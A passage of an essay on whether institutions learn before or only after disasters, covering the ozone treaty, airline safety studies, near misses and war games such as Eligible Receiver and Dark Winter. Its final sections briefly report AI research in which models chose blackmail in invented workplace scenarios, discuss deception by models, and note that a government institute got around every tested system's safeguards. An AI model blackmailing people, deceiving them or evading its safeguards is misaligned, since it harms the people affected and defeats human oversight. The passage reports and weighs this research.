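The costs to everyone else were also small compared with the expected benefits. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the EPA estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had taken part, the estimated benefit to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend heavily on the value officials put on lives saved far in the future, but the cuts would have been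 worthwhile even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold. The American government could therefore commit without first making sure that others would follow.

Many CFC users found the change easier than they had feared. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and some found they could use water instead or redesign the process so the boards needed no cleaning.

### The results so far

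Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The decline is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

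The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress, as is a single year's death toll in aviation. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept more air cold enough for ozone loss. It covered 10.5 million square miles at its greatest extent. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, told NOAA that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

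Newman and colleagues had earlier modelled a world without the treaty, in a 2009 paper in *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, assuming that use of the chemicals would grow by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, 17 percent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, and strong sunlight in a city such as Washington would burn skin in about five minutes. The EPA later estimated that the treaty and its amendments would prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These comparisons probably overstate the treaty's benefits somewhat, because governments would be unlikely to have let CFC use grow for eighty years while the damage became obvious. A realistic alternative is a treaty that came ten or twenty years later, after many more people had been exposed.

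Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed on an amendment to reduce HFCs too. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, allAfrica reports. The 2022 assessment estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

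The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products, because experts once thought that only 0.5 percent escaped and that their use would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published in April 2026 which found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Members postponed a decision on these raw materials in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

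### Catching the CFC-11 cheats

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for making insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a NOAA scientist, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the level of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, and concluded that someone in eastern Asia was probably making it again.

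That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit, reported that eighteen Chinese companies had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 found that by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level and emissions from eastern China had also fallen.

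Here institutions completed a full learning cycle without a disaster. Scientists detected the breach and traced it, a government enforced the rule, and the same instruments confirmed that enforcement had worked. The first public report still came about six years after the rise in emissions began. Chinese officials had little reason to defend the producers, which were small firms saving money on foam.

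Detection also depended on where the stations were. Rigby's team could not locate the rest of the increase, because few instruments could pick up emissions from other parts of the world. In November 2026 the members discussed building more stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them or on measures against illegal trade. The WMO had warned that September that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23, already differ greatly from what countries report, and nobody has fully explained why.

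### Could governments treat AI like CFCs?

Proposals for international AI rules share several features with the ozone agreements. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI, to which governments could add protocols on particular dangers, as they added the Montreal Protocol to the Vienna Convention. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them inputs for AI, such as specialised chips. As with CFCs, countries that stayed out would lose more trade as others joined.

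The main similarity between AI and CFCs is that both have few producers. A handful of companies train frontier models, and very few designers and factories supply most of the advanced chips they need. Regulators could find and inspect them about as easily as they could the makers of CFCs. One difference is that a factory stops supplying its customers when it closes, but a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

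Scientific uncertainty is a weaker objection than it looks, since governments kept negotiating even though forecasts of ozone loss fell from 16 percent to as little as 2 percent in five years. But chemists could test each step of Molina and Rowland's theory in a laboratory, and everyone accepted the same measurement of ozone. Researchers have no agreed measure of how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe, so a panel on AI would find it harder to tell governments when to tighten the rules.

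The economics are much less favourable for AI. People who bought CFCs wanted a cold refrigerator and didn't care which gas was in it. AI companies' customers are paying for general ability, which the pessimists think also makes the systems dangerous. Narrower systems could replace general ones for some work, such as predicting protein shapes, but not for most of what the companies hope to sell. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, whereas a limit on frontier models would threaten the main business of OpenAI or Anthropic.

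Rivalry between states is perhaps the largest difference between ozone and AI. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, and no army's strength depended on them. A government that restrains its AI companies alone may fear falling behind an adversary, so its position is closer to that of the Americans and Soviets in 1946, who rejected each other's terms for controlling atomic weapons. A shared danger could change this calculation, but only if both governments believed in it.

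Finally, ozone depletion is reversible. Ozone forms naturally and constantly, so the layer recovers once the chlorine has gone, and six years of cheating on CFC-11 did only limited damage. This margin for error was partly luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry.

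## Does learning need a disaster first?

Reform can happen without mass death. The Moscow–Washington hotline followed a crisis in which hardly anyone died, and governments cut CFC use before anyone could identify a victim. But something alarming had happened before both agreements, and most of the other reforms came only after people had died.

| Case | Harm before action | Time to binding rule | Did the rule meet the cause? | Did it last? |
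|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision over Cerritos, 1986 | 82 deaths | 16 months | Yes | Yes |
| Lockerbie bombing, 1988 | 270 deaths | About two years | Only for bombs; the 2001 hijackers used knives | No, Congress replaced the system in 2001 |
| Midwest floods, 1993 | About 50 deaths | A few months | No, most prevention money still came after disasters | Yes, with little effect |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | 346 deaths | 26 months from the first crash | Partly, it mostly missed factory faults | Mostly, though Congress exempted two versions |
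| Financial crisis, 2008 | A worldwide recession | 22 months, and years more for the details | Yes for bank capital, no for runs on other firms | Partly, officials have loosened it since 2018 |
| Second World War | More than 60 million deaths | The UN Charter came before the war ended | Partly, the great powers joined but kept a veto | Yes, though the UN is short of money |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | Over 100,000 deaths | No agreement | – | – |
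| Fallout from nuclear tests | Possibly thousands of cancer deaths | Nine years from the *Lucky Dragon* | Yes for fallout, no for the arms race | Yes |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Almost none | Eight months to the hotline | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | No identifiable victims | 13 years from the theory, 28 months from news of the hole | Too weak at first, then yes | Yes, governments tightened it |

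The scale of the harm does not reliably predict the quality of the response. The hotline was among the quickest and most durable of these reforms, while the atomic bombings led to no agreement. Most of the rules that lasted and addressed the problem that prompted them dealt with a fault that engineers or scientists could identify, and they required little sacrifice from powerful parties.

Aviation, ozone and the hotline are in the table partly because they succeeded. People who trust institutions cite them for that reason, and nobody has drawn up a matching list of disasters that changed nothing. The table can show that reform is possible, but not how often it happens.

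### A test of the Law of Continued Failure

A biased sample can still test Yudkowsky's law, because the law rules out recovery by institutions that were failing badly before their disaster. Bank regulators were plainly failing before 2008, yet they largely repaired the capital rules within about six years. Governments in the early 1930s were failing at least as badly when they wrecked one another's trade, yet the currency rules they agreed on in 1944 lasted almost three decades. Both cases count against the law. Airport screening, which was still poor in 2001 after two commissions and two laws, fits it much better, as does flood prevention.

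Yudkowsky explains the law in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* by arguing that people who make many mistakes at once don't know which of their thoughts are mistaken, so they can't switch to correct reasoning when the stakes rise. He accepts that money makes people less overconfident in experiments, but notes that it only reduces the bias, and only when the reward is clear and immediate. This is plausible for one person, but an institution can replace its staff or adopt a rule that somebody else has already worked out, and the legislators who vote for the rule need not understand much of it.

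The law is more plausible as a claim about general competence. None of the shocks in the table made a bad institution good in general. Bank regulators, for example, raised capital requirements after 2008 but did not fix their examiners' excessive caution. Institutions can apparently repair the fault that caused a shock without changing the habits behind it. Yudkowsky's example of the leaked passwords is more pessimistic, since even the specific fault goes unrepaired.

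Airlines look nearly competent from the 1970s on, but their earlier record was much worse. Downer's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety, reports 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would be more than 7,000 a year today. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, reproduce accident rates for individual American airlines. Alaska Airlines' rate fell 97 percent, from 95.5 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.3 in the early 1980s. Braniff, which started with the best record, only halved its rate, from 7.9 to 4.0.

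The worst airlines had the most room to improve, and they had help. They bought safer aircraft that others had designed, and they answered to a regulator. A failing company can rely on more competent organizations in this way, but a national government has fewer to rely on, and it may have none when all governments are handling a problem badly.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

Historical cases are few, so management researchers have looked for learning in industries that keep long records. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997 to see whether an airline learned more when its past troubles had varied causes or similar ones.

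They read the official reports, sorted the causes into 23 types, and measured their variety with the index −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes belonging to each type. An accident with a single cause scores 0, one with two mechanical faults and a pilot's error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot's error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They then compared each airline's score over the previous three years, weighted toward recent years, to its rate of accidents and incidents in the current year, controlling for its size, age and profits.

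Airlines with more varied accidents and incidents had fewer of them afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about four. The same increase in variety across events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Having had more accidents of a given type did not reduce later ones of that type, except where each accident had only one cause.

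An airline executive gave an example of why variety in accidents might help airlines learn. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had an accident after taking off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew left the covers off two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The two events seemed unrelated until managers noticed that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because the company prized punctual departures. If both accidents had been pilots' errors, the managers might have blamed the pilots and stopped there. Variety helped mainly airlines that flew few kinds of aircraft. More complex airlines gained more from the industry's overall experience.

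Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010) compared what organisations that launch rockets learn from failures and from successes. It covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail next time, and successes brought no similar gain. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, about 70 percent of the knowledge from failures would remain after three years, and about 4 percent of the knowledge from successes.

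University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) illustrates the finding with two NASA shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated the incident. After foam destroyed Columbia early the next year, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

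These results are popular, but the method behind many of them has a serious flaw. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) generated random histories of 1,000 attempts. Each attempt had a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so no learning was possible. When they applied the standard method, which predicts the next result from the running totals of past successes and failures, they often got results that indicated strong learning from failure.

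The reason becomes clear when the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. Each group is a run of successes ending in one failure, because the next attempt has one more failure before it and so belongs to the next group. Within every group, the failure therefore comes after the largest number of successes, so the calculation associates accumulated success with a higher risk of failure. Matching the overall failure rate then requires it to associate accumulated failure with a lower risk. The usual tests of statistical significance also fail with running totals like these, so the false result looks reliable.

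Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in American hospitals. Under the standard method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the same method produced in made-up data. They then used a more reliable test on roughly 111,700 transplants, asking whether a death within a day of surgery made the next patient at the same hospital safer. If anything, the next patient was slightly more likely to die, and earlier deaths made no clear difference.

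The paper lists the airline and rocket launch studies among those that used similar methods, but says its results do not refute them. The airline study is probably less vulnerable to the flaw the paper describes, since it used a three-year window instead of a running total. The rocket figures, including the 89 percent, deserve more doubt. The paper won an award in June 2026, and the committee, quoted in Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), wrote that the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions". The committee thought close studies of a few organisations were more informative here than the large samples.

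Those close studies are gloomier. Amy Edmondson, whose fieldwork Bennett and Snyder cite, asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 percent, but said that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame keep quiet, as Sagan found among the crews who handled nuclear weapons.

Learning also seems to depend on the kind of work. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, accept the evidence that organisations learn from failure when failures are rare and have clear causes, but are uncertain whether they do when failures are common and hard to explain. Drug development is closer to the second case. Garzón‐Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, found that companies learned more from success than from failure,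 and that only failures late in development helped.

### Near misses that look like successes

If organisations could learn as much from near misses as from accidents, few would need an accident in order to learn. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), an essay by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, suggests that organisations can learn more from rare events by studying many aspects of each one, hearing many interpretations of it, and treating events that nearly happened as if they had. But near misses are ambiguous, because a pilot who avoids a collision shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them.

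Data on aircraft moving around airports raise the same difficulty. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports one month of surveillance at four airports, during which no aircraft collided on a taxiway. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta, the most of the four, but Atlanta is so busy that this was about one encounter in 12,000. Memphis had only five such events, but they were one in 3,300. Someone could read either airport's figures as a warning or as evidence of skilled controllers.

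People tend to treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. They had not necessarily revised their estimate of the odds, but the danger felt smaller to them.

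How people respond to a near miss depends partly on how they describe it to themselves. A 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, recommended in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people underestimate a hazard when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Leaders can influence this. According to Design World, staff on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 recognised more near misses when managers stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

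Airlines do somewhat better than the participants in these experiments. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used American data from 1990 to 2007 to see which events preceded an improvement in an airline's safety. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. According to Georgetown University, a near miss had to belong to a recognised category that had caused accidents before.

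On 5 March 2000 a Southwest Airlines 737 landed too fast at Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Earlier crews had landed safely after similar steep, fast approaches, so nobody had been given a reason to worry. The army helicopters that flew close to airliners over the Potomac were a similar case. People notice near misses that resemble past disasters, so they are most likely to overlook a hazard that has not yet caused one.

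### Why prevention earns little credit

Even an institution that recognises a danger in time may gain nothing by acting. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared county votes in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in those counties on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about fifteen dollars in later damage.

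The estimate is much higher than the four dollars that Birkland cites, and it rests on a statistical comparison of counties, so the exact figure is uncertain. Governments also spent so little on preparedness that voters had little to notice, so a much larger programme might have won votes. Either way, a president who has to choose between preparedness and relief has a reason to wait and spend on relief after a flood. People who receive relief know it, but people whose houses stayed dry seldom know that a levee protected them.

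Delay can also become a habit. Yudkowsky recalls that in MIRI's early years, people who donated one year usually donated the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. That is one fund-raiser's impression, but it matches the history of flood prevention, which Congress repeatedly approved while postponing most of the spending.

### Acting before the harm

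As with ozone, people acted on recombinant DNA before a disaster. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with the technique, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. These were mandatory only for researchers with NIH funding, but most universities followed them. As experiments showed that the laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab, the NIH relaxed the rules.

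In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several armies were developing them, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but nobody had yet used them widely in war. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban nine years earlier, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had gathered medical and military experts to study the question. The ban still lets armies use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even if these sometimes damage eyes.

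Astronomers had long argued for a systematic search for asteroids that might hit Earth. They got more attention in July 1994, when fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached the target only a few years late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 percent of those over 140 metres by 2020. NASA missed that deadline and had still found fewer than half of them several years later, partly because it was slow to fund the new space telescope the search needed.

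In each case specialists could describe the danger precisely and propose a limited remedy, and the people who had to change their behaviour lost little. Biologists wanted to get back to work, armies gave up a weapon that few of them relied on, and a telescope survey harms no one's business. Acting early has worked less well where more was at stake. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned shells designed to spread poison gas, before any army had used them. During the First World War both sides fired them in huge numbers, because each feared the advantage the other would gain.

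The year-2000 computer repairs were far more expensive. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The remedy was tedious but well understood, and the deadline was fixed and public. A company that ignored the problem would also suffer the failure itself, unlike a company that pollutes the air. The US government estimated that American organisations spent roughly $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though the fault caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

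Many people concluded that the year-2000 danger had been a hoax, pointing out that Italy and other countries had prepared much less and suffered hardly more. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old programs, and that much of their software came from companies that had already corrected it for American customers. The quiet New Year fits both explanations, and it also fits the possibility that the work was necessary but cost more than it should have. Investigators can examine the wreckage of an air crash, but to judge whether precautions prevented a disaster, they need a similar place that took none. For the year-2000 problem, as for ozone, hardly any such place existed.

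## Can exercises and demonstrations take the place of a disaster?

If people overlook near misses and voters don't reward prevention, officials need another way to discover that they are unprepared, such as staging the failure. In a war game or emergency exercise, officials make decisions in an invented crisis and organisers tell them the consequences. In a demonstration, specialists get permission to do something harmful on a small scale and show officials the result.

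War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an essay from the US Army War College, notes that scholars disagree about how much games teach policymakers. It argues that individuals do the learning, and that organisations change only when people in authority make them change. A staged failure therefore has to convince someone powerful, and someone must then have the responsibility, money and time to fix the problem. Several well-known exercises convinced people but did not lead to the needed fixes.

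### Breaking into the Pentagon

Before Kenneth Minihan became director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1996, he ran an air force centre whose staff often caught hackers in military networks, but few senior officers cared. He spent a year getting permission for a real break-in, and on 9 June 1997 a team of 25 NSA staff began attacking the Defense Department's computers with equipment and software that anyone could buy.

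The organisers had set aside two weeks for this exercise, Eligible Receiver, but the team broke into the whole network in four days. Kaplan (2016) recounts in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* that most of the officers running the command centre's servers never noticed. John Hamre, the new deputy defence secretary, distrusted the NSA and had earlier told Minihan that a briefing on the subject was giving him a headache. After seeing the team's records of the break-in, he asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and learned that nobody was.

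Judging by the dates, the exercise led less directly to what is now US Cyber Command than is usually said, including in Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018). In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, two teenagers broke into military systems, and once again no one took charge, according to a history by JTF-GNO, a later form of the unit the Pentagon eventually created. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that unit's creation that July, and it began work on 30 December. Its first commander, John Campbell, said that it grew out of the exercise and that the real attack had reinforced the lesson (Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999)).

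Campbell had presented the exercise's results to Hamre, so he was not a neutral witness, but his version is plausible. The exercise had already shown senior officials what was wrong, so they could see what the February attack meant. It is harder to say whether they would have acted without that attack. Even after it, they had to settle a dispute, because the navy objected to air force officers taking both of the unit's top posts, as the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes.

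### What Reagan saw in 1983

The officers of 1997 should not have been surprised. On 4 June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether this could happen. Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think", according to the extract from Kaplan's *Dark Territory* on Barnes & Noble's website.

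Fifteen months of memos and meetings led to a presidential directive on computer security in September 1984, which put the NSA in charge of protecting all the country's computer networks. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role at home, and the subject dropped out of high-level politics for about twelve years.

The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had warned of the danger in a 1967 paper. The scientist building the military's first computer network at the time had asked not to be burdened with a security requirement. So *WarGames* brought the president a specialist's old warning, much as Kingdon's theory would suggest. Cause and effect are unusually clear because Reagan's question started the work and no attack came in between, but the result did not last.

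Nine days after Reagan watched the film, several hundred American officers and officials began a secret war game called Proud Prophet. Thomas Schelling, the economist who had suggested it, wanted to test the war plans with the real decision-makers. Vessey and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, therefore made the American decisions themselves, through stand-ins who hid their involvement. The game began with a Soviet attack on West Germany. Weinberger ordered small nuclear strikes, expecting the Soviet side to stop, but it retaliated. Both sides used a hotline to explain themselves, but neither believed the other. The game ended with half a billion simulated deaths.

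Paul Bracken, who kept a record of the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey dropped several strategies afterwards, including early use of nuclear weapons. That would have been a large change, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that Weinberger had signed guidance embracing "protracted nuclear war" in March 1982. But the evidence comes mainly from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, because the Pentagon has blacked out much of the official report. NATO also kept its option of using nuclear weapons first. War games in 2004 and 2018 ended in similar catastrophes, yet by 2026 American officials were again planning a larger role for limited nuclear strikes.

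In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and it left him "greatly depressed". He still concluded, in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent such a war. The political scientist Beth Fischer counts the film, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war and the Able Archer scare among the shocks that had turned him towards conciliation by January 1984.

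*Reagan's Plan*, a Hoover Institution review of her book, disputes this. It argues that Reagan had planned for years to rebuild American strength and then negotiate, and notes that his January speech opened by declaring the rebuilding a success. His diary fits that reading a little better. People can be shaken by a staged disaster and still conclude that they were right all along.

### Smallpox in Oklahoma City

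In the Dark Winter exercise, held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former public figures tried to manage an imaginary smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The scenario began with cases in Oklahoma City and only 12 million doses of vaccine in the country, and the players ran out of vaccine while the disease was still spreading. Lakoff describes in *Unprepared* how the organisers then took a video of the exercise to congressional leaders and the White House.

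The exercise alarmed few people at first, according to Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine. The September 11 attacks came next, followed within weeks by letters containing anthrax. Tara O'Toole, one of the exercise's designers, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September, and the magazine reports that the government ordered new vaccine within the week.

Dark Winter deserves less credit in light of the full history. *America scrambles for antidotes and vaccines* (Usborne, 2001) reports that the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000. Cheney accepted the case for a dose for every American after watching the video, and President Bush agreed on 4 October, the day a man in Florida was diagnosed with anthrax. *Bush Administration Orders Smallpox Vaccine* (PBS NewsHour, 2001) dates the large contract to late November, after weeks of negotiation. It would bring the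 supply to enough for 286 million people. Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, called Dark Winter a dramatic briefing but said "we were well on this road already".

Dark Winter probably influenced what the government bought once officials were frightened. The anthrax letters could as easily have led them to concentrate on anthrax, since nobody had released smallpox. O'Toole and her colleagues had a specific remedy ready when the policy window opened, and the size of the new smallpox vaccine stockpile is perhaps the best evidence of their influence.

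### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise's report concluded that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope" with one, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Officials had more than three years to act on this finding before COVID-19 arrived.

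The exercises led to some reform. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that in Scotland 8 of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete when the pandemic struck, including fitting protective masks to staff and expanding social care. One reason, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, is that the government put planning for a disorderly exit from the European Union first. Another was secrecy. Peters's *Lloyd*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that ministers and officials had withheld the lessons from local councils, which run social care.

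The exercise also had a flaw that better follow-up would not have fixed. Exercises usually test the plan their designers already have. This one rehearsed influenza, and British plans concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects instead of stopping its spread. If officials had carried out every recommendation, they would have had more masks and care beds in 2020, but still no good plan for containing a new virus.

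The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and hospitals responded to a simulated influenza that began in China and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. The organisers found too little money, scarce supplies and confusion about who was in charge, and the administration then did little about these problems, according to HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*.

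That judgement is a little harsh, because no health department could have rebuilt its supply chains between August and January. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month in which doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. But the gaps were old. The majority report of the US Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2022) found that reforms proposed after earlier health crises had gone "unimplemented for years".

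The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) includes a section titled "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from experience. It proposes that governments set out their findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, and keep both in a single online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. This is similar to the rule that requires American transport officials to respond to crash investigators.

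### Staged warnings about AI

In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises for officials and AI company staff on attacks involving AI systems. The exercises led directly to a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, which the agency published in January 2025. This is a modest result, because the sharing is voluntary.

Other games simulate countries and companies racing to build powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising. Races made the game's world less stable, and players who reached international agreements found them hard to keep. The paper relies on the facilitators' observations, so it can't show whether any player behaved differently at work afterward.

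A written scenario reached higher in government. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an American race with China that ends, in one version, with AI killing everyone. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that he had read it. In July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The administration asked a government centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but the plan's main aim was faster development.

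Laboratories have meanwhile tried to produce misalignment on purpose. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that models from every developer it tested sometimes chose harmful acts such as blackmail in invented workplace situations, though it knew of no such case in real use. California legislators took the possibility of deception by models seriously enough to address it in the frontier model law they passed that September. The law makes some deception by a model a reportable incident, but only when it happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

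The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that companies give it access to and publishes some of the results. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The institute could not order a company to fix a model or delay its release.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks and urged them to protect their systems. Finance officials had seldom reacted so fast to an AI model. They faced a specific danger, already supervised the institutions involved, and were proposing a remedy the banks wanted anyway. They asked for better defences, but limits on the next such model were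 not on the agenda.

### Are staged failures too contrived?

Dark Winter's designers looked at 34 European smallpox outbreaks and based their rate of spread on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff explains that they chose it because it would produce a worsening crisis, not because it was the most likely, and that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster. A sceptic can fairly ignore the death toll, but whatever the rate of spread, the United States really had only about 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine and no plan for sharing them out. Eligible Receiver was even harder to dismiss, because the break-in was real. The NSA team also found strangers, traceable to French internet addresses, hacking the same network.

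Critics of the AI demonstrations make a similar complaint. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed the blackmail result because researchers had adjusted the scenario hundreds of times to get it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, makes the criticism more carefully. It compares research on AI scheming with the 1970s experiments on teaching apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and read human motives into ambiguous behaviour.

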